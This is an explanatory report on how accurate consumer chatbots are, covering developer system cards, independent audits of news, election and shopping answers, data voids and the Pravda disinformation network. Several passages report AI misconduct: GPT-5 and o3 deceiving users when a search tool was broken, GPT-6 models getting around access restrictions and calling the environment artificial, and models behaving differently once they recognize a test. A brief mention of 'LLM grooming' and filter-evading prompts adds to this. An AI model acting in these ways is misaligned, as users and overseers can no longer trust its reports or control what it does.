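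A grader's mistakes can make the difference between two models look smaller than it is. Suppose one model gets 3 percent of its claims wrong and another gets 1 percent wrong, and the grader catches all these errors but also flags 2 percent of the true claims. The measured error rates would be about 5 and 3 percent, so a threefold difference would look smaller than twofold. Self-assessment therefore doesn't always exaggerate the better model's advantage. Luna could be further behind Sol than it appears in the August figures.

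A grader with web access is best at catching claims that the web contradicts. It is less reliable when online sources are wrong, which is when users most need an independent check. For example, if a chatbot takes a wrong opening year from a hotel's website and the grader finds the same page, the grader may mark the year as correct.

A developer can also train its models against a similar grader. The models might then learn to avoid the errors that this grader catches, and the score would improve more than the answers do. The August card contains no evidence that this happened, but a test that the developer doesn't control would be less vulnerable to this problem.

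A company's test results can also differ from its own live data. In the August card's tests, Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no such decline when it tried Sol with real users. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. Tests of factual accuracy could similarly make a model look better or worse than it is with real users.

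### GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI published the system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, a day before GPT-6 Luna began to reach free users. 华尔街见闻 reported that both models did better than their GPT-5.6 versions on almost every measure of factual accuracy, including the medical, legal and financial questions. Free users therefore probably got another improvement two months after the last one. These results don't show whether the gap between Luna and Sol widened or narrowed, because the two models could have improved by different amounts.

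The card has a separate section on conversations that users had flagged. Pogorelec reported in September that GPT-6 Luna, at higher reasoning effort, matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of this kind. If GPT-5.6 Sol did as well on that test as it did in August, Luna must have made about 43 percent fewer errors than its predecessor did in August (1 − 40/70). Extra reasoning and a newer version can therefore make up for a smaller model, at least on these conversations. But this result doesn't apply to most free users, who see answers at low effort.

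GPT-6's longer answers could cancel out some of its improvement. On HealthBench Professional, Luna's average answer grew by 81 percent, and Sol's grew by 51 percent, from 2,894 to 4,360 characters. If the number of claims grew in proportion, Luna's claim error rate would have to fall by about 45 percent to keep the number of false claims per answer the same.

OpenAI corrects its health scores for length because longer answers have more chances to mention what the graders are looking for. On HealthBench Professional, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Luna would therefore lose about 9.7 points, compared with 2.7 for its predecessor. The correction changes only the score, so any false claims remain in the answers users read.

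According to Franzen, OpenAI recommends Luna to developers for tightly defined jobs, such as summarizing, extracting information and answering straightforward questions. But free ChatGPT users ask it anything, including hard questions about their health or a lawsuit. Luna's results on difficult prompts therefore matter more for them than for many of the developers who pay for it.

The October card is still the most relevant one for free users because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers new versions of Astra and Sol but not of Luna.

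### When the search tool is broken

A model that tries to verify a claim can fail because the search service is down or a page doesn't load. An honest chatbot would then tell the user that it couldn't search, and it could still answer from memory if it said so. A chatbot that instead writes "according to the town council, the footbridge opened in 1911" has hallucinated the date and falsely implied that it checked. This is worse for the user than an ordinary guess because the citation makes the date seem more credible.

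In 2025, OpenAI tested how often GPT-5 deceived users instead of admitting that a tool wasn't working. It gave the model questions that required a tool such as web browsing, then switched the tool off or made it return error codes. The GPT-5 thinking model deceived the user in 11 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent for o3, an earlier reasoning model. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them.

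The cards for GPT-6 include a test called "Broken Search Tool", which seems to be a successor to this one. OpenAI ran it on GPT-6 Astra in September (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) and on Sol and Luna in October. Both cards list it under deceptive interactions with users, not under hallucinations, so a reader who checks only the hallucination results will miss a test that bears directly on whether a chatbot discloses that its answers are unverified.

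The test matters more now that GPT-6 can start its answer before a search is finished. If the search then fails, the model may already have shown the user a confident opening. An honest answer would have to retract that opening, which is probably harder for the model than reporting the failure at the start.

A good score would still leave some doubt about how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI wrote in the October card that its models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, 华尔街见闻 reports. This came up in an evaluation of whether models try to get around access restrictions, where some justified a forbidden action by saying the environment was artificial. A search tool that fails repeatedly could also look like a test, and a model might then report the failure more readily than it would if a real search timed out.

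In the test of access restrictions, the smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, got around the restriction in 15.9 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the larger model, Sol. Getting around a restriction is different from inventing search results, but this result is a reason not to assume that Luna would be less honest than Sol when its search tool breaks.

### Anthropic's test of false premises

Anthropic measures how often its models reject a false premise in a question, such as the existence of a second footbridge in Harwick Fell, instead of answering as if it were true. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), one of the company's most capable models, compares it with two others:

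| Model | Rejected the false premise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% | 20.0% |

Haiku failed 1.8 times as often as Opus. This is close to the 1.75 for Luna and Sol only by coincidence, because the two companies measured different things, but the small model did clearly worse in both cases. The improvement from Opus to Mythos Preview was much smaller.

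More searching might not fix these errors. A model that doesn't check whether the second footbridge exists will search for its opening date, and may take the first one's date from the town council's page. The model has to check the question as well as the answer, which takes either knowledge of the subject or a habit of looking for evidence that what the question asks about exists.

Rejection rates for false premises need a matching test on true ones, because a model that rejected every premise would score perfectly on the first test and be useless. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested almost never rejected a valid programming request. If Claude behaves the same way, the higher rates for Opus and Mythos Preview reflect a better ability to identify false premises rather than a tendency to reject premises in general.

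It is less clear that size explains the gap. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, two OpenAI models that differed mainly in size did equally badly on invented software packages. Haiku 4.5 is older than Opus 4.6 as well as smaller, so the gap may come from improvements Anthropic made to its training in between. If so, Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026, should have closed much of it.

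## Independent audits of the chatbots people use

In an independent audit, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers question chatbots and judge the answers, so the developer controls neither the questions nor the judging. Audits often find higher error rates than developers report, partly because auditors count more kinds of mistakes.

Four recent audits are large or widely reported. The BBC and 21 other broadcasters tested answers about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies disinformation, tested answers about voting. Schaul and Duncan (2026) had chatbots list the races and candidates on local ballots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 for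 The Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about claims that were spreading online.

| | EBU | de la Fuente and colleagues | Schaul and Duncan | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of test | May–June 2025 | June 2026 | Before the 2026 midterms | From February 2026 |
| Questions | 30 about current news | 20 per state for ten US states, in English and Spanish | A voter guide for an address in every US county | One about each claim it was about to check |
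| Answers | 2,709 | 2,400 | More than 3,000 | Total not given |
| Products | Free ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Free default models from six developers, five of them through an API | Six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Alexa+ | ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models, through an API |
| Graders | 271 journalists | Seven analysts, helped by a language model | Reporters | Fact-checkers |
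| Main result | 45% had a significant problem | 29% of English answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or false | 22% of guides that named a congressional district named the wrong one | 39 major errors |

None of the four compared a free chatbot with its paid version.

### What the EBU's 45 percent counts

The EBU's 45 percent is the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind, not the share that were false. It includes answers whose only problem was a missing source, too little context or an opinion presented as fact.

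The 30 questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster put them to the free versions of the four chatbots and asked the chatbots to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Its journalists then rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

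| Share of answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy, without misquotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |

The last row is calculated from the EBU's counts. Gemini looks twice as bad as the others overall, mainly because its sources were missing, wrong or impossible to check, but it had the fewest serious factual mistakes.

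Across all four chatbots, 20 percent of answers had a serious accuracy problem, counting misquotations. Some 48 percent had at least a minor inaccuracy, not counting misquotations.

Many of the wrong answers were out of date. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Answers about fast-moving stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots almost never dealt with uncertainty by declining to answer. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added.

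The graders worked for broadcasters that compete with chatbots for audiences and want regulators to act against them. Hiding the chatbots' names kept the graders from favoring any of the four, but they could still have graded all four too strictly. Few users would also ask a chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's reporting, as the test questions did, and this request may have caused some of the sourcing problems.

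The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. A repeat would be useful because the original was soon out of date. Free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the test, but its default model was already GPT-5 when the results came out.

Chatbots have made similar mistakes when giving consumer advice. The British consumer organization Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot and Perplexity, and judged them generally good at summarizing what they found on the web. In a wider test, experts rated six tools' answers to 40 questions about money, law, health and travel, and found "repeated factual errors" in all six, The Independent reported. Copilot, for example, said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is canceled or delayed. Which? called this misleading.

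### Questions about how to vote

De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states, on topics such as registration, identification and voting by mail. They first compiled full reference answers from official sources, then asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish. Another five prompts per state contained disputed claims, such as that voting by noncitizens is widespread.

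In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent were correct on the main point but left out something a voter might need, 6 percent were outdated, and 6 percent were false in some other way. So the 29 percent in the headline result includes more omissions than false statements.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 84 percent of the time. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61 and 66 percent. ISD chose all six as default consumer models, so a free user's choice of company could matter a lot. Every model did worse in Spanish, where the average fell to 55 percent, mostly because of omissions.

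All the models in the audit could search the web, but some answers to the ordinary questions cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of those answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were.

This fits with skipped searches making answers worse, although a model may also skip searches more often on questions it would have answered badly anyway. It doesn't show that cheap models skip more searches than expensive ones. On the prompts with disputed claims, about 3 percent of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no links. Price can't explain that difference, because the same models answered in both languages at the same prices.

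The models also gave outdated rules even when they searched. Arizona lets voters fix a mail-ballot signature that officials can't match. Five of the six models said voters had five business days after the election to do this, which was the limit under an earlier law. The limit for 2026 is five calendar days. With the election on Tuesday, November 3, a voter who trusted the chatbot could have turned up on November 10, two days too late.

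The wording of a question also affected the result. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. The models mentioned this fallback in 10 of 12 answers when asked directly about the number, but explained it in only 4 of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail.

### Why election audits disagree

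In an October 2026 study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. That rate is similar to the 12 percent that de la Fuente and colleagues found for English answers, excluding omissions. In 5.9 percent of the answers in the October study, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

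Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. ChatGPT therefore did better than Claude in both studies, which makes it less likely that either result was due to the choice of questions. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Two other audits found much higher rates. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Grok's rate was nearly 52 percent, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI also found that 90 percent of answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection", but that figure counts bias and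 poor source selection as well as inaccuracy, so it is not a factual error rate.

The think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion app Replika before the 2026 Scottish election. It found factual errors in 34.1 percent of answers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. One answer included a made-up candidate, and another gave the wrong date for the election.

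These rates range from 12 to 36 percent, but they aren't directly comparable. Forum AI and Demos counted any answer with a factual error, while de la Fuente and colleagues put each answer in a single category. The questions also differed. Rules for registering to vote are on official websites, but a minor candidate's record may not be.

### Voter guides and the figure of 48 percent

In the Washington Post test, 48 percent of the guides failed to say which congressional district an address was in. Some coverage treats this figure as the chatbots' error rate. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the finding correctly in the text, but the line under the headline calls it "a nearly 48-percent error rate".

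The other 52 percent of guides named a district, and 22 percent of those named the wrong one. Out of 100 guides, about 48 named no district, 41 named the right one and 11 named the wrong one. About 59 were therefore inadequate for a voter who wanted a complete guide, but only about 11 made a false statement about the district.

Counting omissions as errors would also change which chatbots look worst. Schaul and Duncan found that Claude and Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Omitting the district is safer for a voter than naming the wrong one, but it doesn't help them much.

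The 11 percent figure covers only congressional districts, and the guides contained other errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. For an address in Wyoming, Claude presented a candidate for state treasurer and a candidate for superintendent of public instruction as opponents for the US Senate. Some of the false statements repeated errors on websites that AI tools had helped to write.

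The United States has about 3,100 counties, so the total of just over 3,000 guides suggests that each address went to only one chatbot. If so, small differences between the chatbots' results could be due to chance, because each chatbot was tested on different addresses.

### Tests that start from a false claim

Tests of whether a chatbot will repeat a rumor are useful to fact-checkers, but they are a poor measure of how often ordinary answers are wrong, because almost every test question concerns something false.

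Full Fact's reporters put a neutral question about a claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models before publishing their fact check, and again afterward. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a plane window as real, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defenses.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Its total of 39 counts list entries, and one entry can include several models. The 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers, 23 of them from Grok and 9 from ChatGPT.

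OpenAI and Google objected to the test. OpenAI said that using the API didn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. The use of links may explain why the models misidentified some pictures, but when a model can't open a picture, its answer should state that instead of describing the picture as real.

Google said that the models were out of date and that, when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the site "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact checks were probably already online. Full Fact had seen models correct their answers by citing its articles, so the retest doesn't show what Gemini would have said while the rumors were new.

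NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests about ten chatbots on false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated such claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). In January 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was more than 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

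As the share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 35 percent, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero over the same year, according to NewsGuard figures cited by the EBU. If all the other answers rejected the false claim, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Both shares rose because the chatbots now answered questions they had previously declined.

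The results also depend on how familiar a claim is. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked questions such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". De la Fuente and colleagues found that the models they tested rejected disputed election claims in 91 percent of English answers and endorsed them in about 1 percent. Journalists had already debunked many of those claims at length, so the models had good material to draw on.

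### Which model gave the answer?

Auditors can't tell from a chatbot's name which model it runs, and even knowing the model isn't always enough to establish what users get. Full Fact used the API partly because it couldn't tell which version an app was running. Like the benchmarks, API tests leave out the app's own instructions and any extra safeguards for elections.

ChatGPT's 89 percent, the best score in the ISD audit, may not apply to the free product. The audit lists GPT-5.5 as ChatGPT's default model, but free users in June 2026 had the quicker GPT-5.5 Instant. The score is too high for the free product if the API supplied a model that reasoned for longer, but it could be too low if the app's own instructions improved its answers about elections.

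The models also changed before readers saw the results. By the time ISD published its figures in September, free ChatGPT users had moved to GPT-5.6 Luna. Companies sometimes react to an audit, too. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides after The Post contacted them, and Amazon paused the feature in Alexa. Readers who repeated the test after the article appeared might therefore have found no problems.

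Auditors also look where they expect to find mistakes. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because they had recent rule changes, lawsuits and controversies, and they warn against treating the results as a national average.

Asking each question only once makes the results less certain, because the same model can answer correctly one day and wrongly the next. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on a newer project that asks leading models the same questions every day. After ten weeks and 22 questions, the answers were accurate on many topics, and no model repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive ones. But models sometimes presented old figures as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere.

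### Free and paid versions compared

The EBU's main study, the ISD audit and the Which? finance test covered only free versions or free default models. They show that free products make serious mistakes, but they can't show whether paying would have prevented any of them.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked eight AI search tools, including free and paid versions of Perplexity and Grok, to identify news articles from excerpts. The paid versions identified more articles correctly, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined to answer less often.

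Suppose a free tool answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines the other 20. If its paid version answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly, someone who pays gets ten more correct answers and ten more false ones. The Tow Center's result is therefore evidence of a knowledge gap between people who pay and people who don't, but it contradicts the idea that paying always reduces false statements.

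The free tools were not cautious, however. ChatGPT's search tool answered all 200 questions and got 28 percent completely right and 57 percent completely wrong, The Next Web reports. The Tow Center, quoted by Dawn, concluded that the tools were "generally bad at declining to answer questions they couldn't answer accurately". Identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual task, and all these products have changed since the test.

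A 2026 study of psychotic prompts, messages like those that someone with delusions might send, found that the free version of ChatGPT was far more likely than the paid one to respond inappropriately. The study measured judgment, not factual accuracy. A chatbot that gives practical advice to a user who wants to hide from imaginary pursuers can do harm without saying anything false. The result matters for safety, but it doesn't show how the two versions' error rates differ on questions about voting or history.

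*AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, published by The Decoder, describes the BBC's first round of testing, in which 45 BBC journalists judged chatbot answers to 100 news questions in December 2024. That round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, along with standard Gemini. The 2025 round used free versions of all four. Between the rounds, the share of the answers the BBC tested that had a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with a serious accuracy problem fell from 31 to 25 percent. Because the rounds took place at different times, these changes may not reflect the difference between paid and free versions.

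The BBC's figures don't support a gap in accuracy between free and paid chatbots, though they can't rule one out. Accuracy problems fell after the switch from paid to free versions. If the paid versions had been much more accurate, the problems should have increased, unless the products improved a lot in the roughly six months between rounds. The questions also changed, and with only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the fall could be chance. ChatGPT ran on the GPT-4o model in both rounds and its accuracy didn't improve, as one would expect if its free and paid versions were then much alike.

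Full Fact's list allows a rough comparison by model size. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the faster and cheaper model, appears in 11 of the entries from before publication, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7. If all three faced the same questions, size made almost no difference within one generation, while the newer model did somewhat better. The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on more than 22,000 questions about British public services and similarly found that both small and large models "can do the job". Both results concern models outside their consumer apps, so they are only indirect evidence about what subscribers get.

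Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test of free ChatGPT by Cicek and three colleagues. They took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether research had supported each one. The free version was right 76.5 percent of the time in 2024 (ChatGPT-3.5) and 80 percent in 2025 (ChatGPT-5 mini). Over ten identical prompts, ChatGPT was consistently right on only about 73 percent of the hypotheses.

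The researchers compared these scores with the 50 percent expected from guessing, but that standard is too low. ChatGPT recognized only 16.4 percent of the unsupported hypotheses. If that figure applies to 2025, ChatGPT could have scored 80 percent overall only if at least 76 percent of the hypotheses were supported. A program that always answered "true" would then also have scored at least 76 percent.

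## How unreliable web pages end up in answers

A source error starts with a bad web page, like those behind some of the mistakes in The Washington Post's voter guides. The page must pass through several steps before it affects an answer, and each step needs a different check.

### The steps of a searched answer

When a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, the model first turns the question into one or more queries. Google told NPR that its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, can run several related searches for one question. A query tends to keep the question's assumptions. If someone asks when the second footbridge in Harwick Fell opened, but the town has only one, the search will favor pages that mention a second. The model could prevent this by first checking whether the second footbridge exists.

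A search index, which is a searchable copy of much of the web, then returns a ranked list of pages. The list can include only pages that exist, so if the hotel's page is the only one in the index that gives a date for the footbridge, it will come first even if the hotel's website is unreliable. Here it is useful to check the website instead of the claim, by looking at who runs it, how old it is, and whether it appears on a list of known fakes.

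Next, the chatbot's software opens a few of the pages. If it opens only the hotel's page, the model has nothing to compare the date with. More pages help only if they are independent, because three travel sites that copied the hotel's date will repeat any error in it. To check the date, the chatbot needs a page with its own evidence, such as the town council's. If the first search has already found that page, reading it takes little extra work.

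The model then picks out the facts it needs and rewords them. It might take the railway station's date from the council's page by mistake, or leave out the word "reportedly". Comparing the draft with the page would catch both errors, but not the hotel's wrong date.

Finally, the chatbot attaches links. In the Tow Center's 2025 test, some AI search tools made up links or cited copies of news articles instead of the originals, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Licensing their content to AI companies did not guarantee publishers correct citations. Opening each link and looking for the claim would expose such errors, but users have to do this themselves unless the company automates it.

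A false sentence with a link is a source error if the source was wrong, and a hallucination if the model misread a good source. A link can also lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence. This is a separate fault, because the sentence may still be true.

### Data voids

A data void is a topic that few good web pages cover. Data voids affected search engines long before chatbots, but search engines show a list of links, so a user may notice how poor the results are. A chatbot can turn one weak page into a well-written paragraph that reads like any other answer.

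Data voids can appear suddenly. The British retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and after Next bought it, it no longer had its own website, which a search engine would normally have ranked above imitators. The lack of an official site also made fake Russell & Bromley shops more convincing, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*. Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, found links to a cloned version of the store in ChatGPT's shopping results, TechSpot reports. People who order from such sites receive nothing, and the scammers get their payment details.

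In 2026, a BBC journalist deliberately filled a data void by publishing a blog post that falsely claimed the journalist was a champion hot-dog eater. ChatGPT repeated the claim to other people as fact, according to Futurism. Presumably nobody else had written about the journalist's hot-dog eating, so no page contradicted the post. One invented page on an obscure subject can therefore be enough to get a false claim into a chatbot's answers, but this case doesn't show how often that works or whether one page could outweigh good coverage of a well-known subject.

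Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search marketing, ran a larger experiment with an invented brand. It published an official page of questions and answers about the brand, along with three fake sources that contradicted each other. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT cited the official page in 84 percent of its answers. ChatGPT also didn't guess at details that the page explicitly withheld, so it doesn't simply accept any page it finds. But because the brand was made up, the official page was no truer than the others, and the experiment measured only which pages chatbots rely on. Claude answered throughout that the brand didn't exist, but it visited none of the pages, which one critic said could count as a failure.

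Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues tested models on false stories that had little credible coverage. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article that Abu-Fadel edited from an AI draft, reports that the models rejected stories 93 percent of the time when at least one certified fact-checker had addressed them, and 76 percent of the time otherwise. The difference is consistent with the idea that reliable pages help keep false claims out of answers. However, fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other reliable sources may also cover, so the fact checks may not explain all of the difference. Full Fact also found that chatbots made mistakes about false claims even after it had published its fact checks.

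A topic can have good coverage in one language and almost none in another. In a NewsGuard audit in seven languages, leading chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals to answer as failures (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). Chatbots can also help, because they can read sources in languages the user can't. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR about a chatbot that found the only rebuttal to a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarized it in English.

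### Fake shops in shopping advice

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, tested the shopping advice of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked all three the same questions about 151 brands, from Lululemon and Birkenstock to much smaller ones. The questions included where to buy a brand, whether it shipped abroad and what regional websites it had. The Verge reported the results in November, and *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarized them. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security news site, describes the method in more detail.

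Risky sites appeared in about 9 percent of the 6,795 answers. The rate was 15 percent for Perplexity, 8 percent for ChatGPT and 4 percent for Gemini. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned against it. This means about five in every 100 answers recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24 percent of its answers that showed a risky site.

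Podqi's figures, including the 15 percent for Perplexity, cover more than answers that sent people to a scam. Podqi counted sites that pretended to be a brand's own, sellers of suspected counterfeits, abandoned web addresses, and sites that a chatbot mentioned only to warn against them. An abandoned address does no harm unless a scammer takes it over. The company sells protection from this kind of fraud, so it benefits from a high number. It used its own questions, and the test didn't measure how many shoppers click on such links or lose money. The rate fell from 12 to 7 percent between two rounds in the same month, so another test could easily get a different result.

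The differences between questions are probably more reliable, and they fit the idea of data voids. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. They appeared in 16 percent of answers about international shipping and regional websites. The chatbots sometimes invented regional websites for brands that have none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy store and guaranteed that its products were genuine. It may have taken the guarantee from the site, since a fake store would want buyers to believe its goods are real.

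### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

For its June 2025 audit of false claims in the news, NewsGuard collected 330 answers from 11 chatbots. About 28 percent of the answers repeated the false claim and 12 percent gave no answer (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*). NewsGuard adds the two to get its fail rate, so reports of the same audit could give either 28 or 40 percent. Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, so a single answer changed its score by more than three percentage points.

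In the most recent edition, from May 2026, NewsGuard again tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims. Its public summary gives no overall rate, so January's figure of more than 28 percent is the latest available. The summary names ChatGPT-5.2 as the version tested, but free users had GPT-5.5 Instant from May 5. NewsGuard either tested an old model or copied January's list of models, which is identical.

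The audits count false answers but don't establish where the falsehoods came from. A chatbot could repeat a claim because it found a bad page, learned the claim in training, or accepted the question's premise. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise in NewsGuard's false-answer rates partly to web access, which made chatbots more accurate on some questions but exposed them to false reports. Some chatbots mistook propaganda sites for the news outlets they imitated.

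### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to plant false claims in chatbots' answers. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The pages could affect answers if companies train models on them or if a chatbot retrieves them when it searches for news.

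In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. They repeated the stories in 34 percent of their answers, debunked them in 48 percent and gave no answer in 18 percent, according to infoDOCKET (2025). The fail rate, which counts both repeated stories and non-answers, was therefore 52 percent. In May, the fail rate on claims from the network was 24 percent, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). The chatbots may have improved, or the claims in May may have been easier to reject.

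Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that grooming explains these results. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of those. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8 percent), almost all from Copilot, but only four of these answers used the link to support a false claim.

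All 34 answers came from prompts about narrow claims, such as details about biological laboratories that only Pravda sites had reported. None came from the three prompts about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of prompts. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else. By their account, this happens only if a user asks a very specific question on a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards also fail.

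They also criticize NewsGuard's March report for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules. They say it used obscure prompts meant to get around safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. These differences in method could explain much of the gap between 34 and 5 percent.

The study is good evidence that the network had not changed chatbots' answers about the war in general. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a manipulator would have the best chance of succeeding in a data void. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids for this reason. Lawfare warns that propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void artificially. Both explanations would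 then be true, because propagandists would supply the page and the chatbot would use it for lack of better ones. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that news organizations fill data voids, and that search engines put warnings on searches with few good results and pass them to chatbots.

A newer test suggests that chatbots handle such claims better than ordinary search does. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, using one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories in about three-quarters of their answers. They failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent, Abu-Fadel reports, which leaves roughly 18 percent that were mixed. In 18 of 120 ordinary searches, or 15 percent, the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

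In one of the mixed answers, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI wrote that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Checking Le Point's website for the article would have shown that the video was fake.

NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have caused the failures, or Claude may have been more likely to fail anyway on stories that few reliable pages covered.

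### Google's AI Overviews

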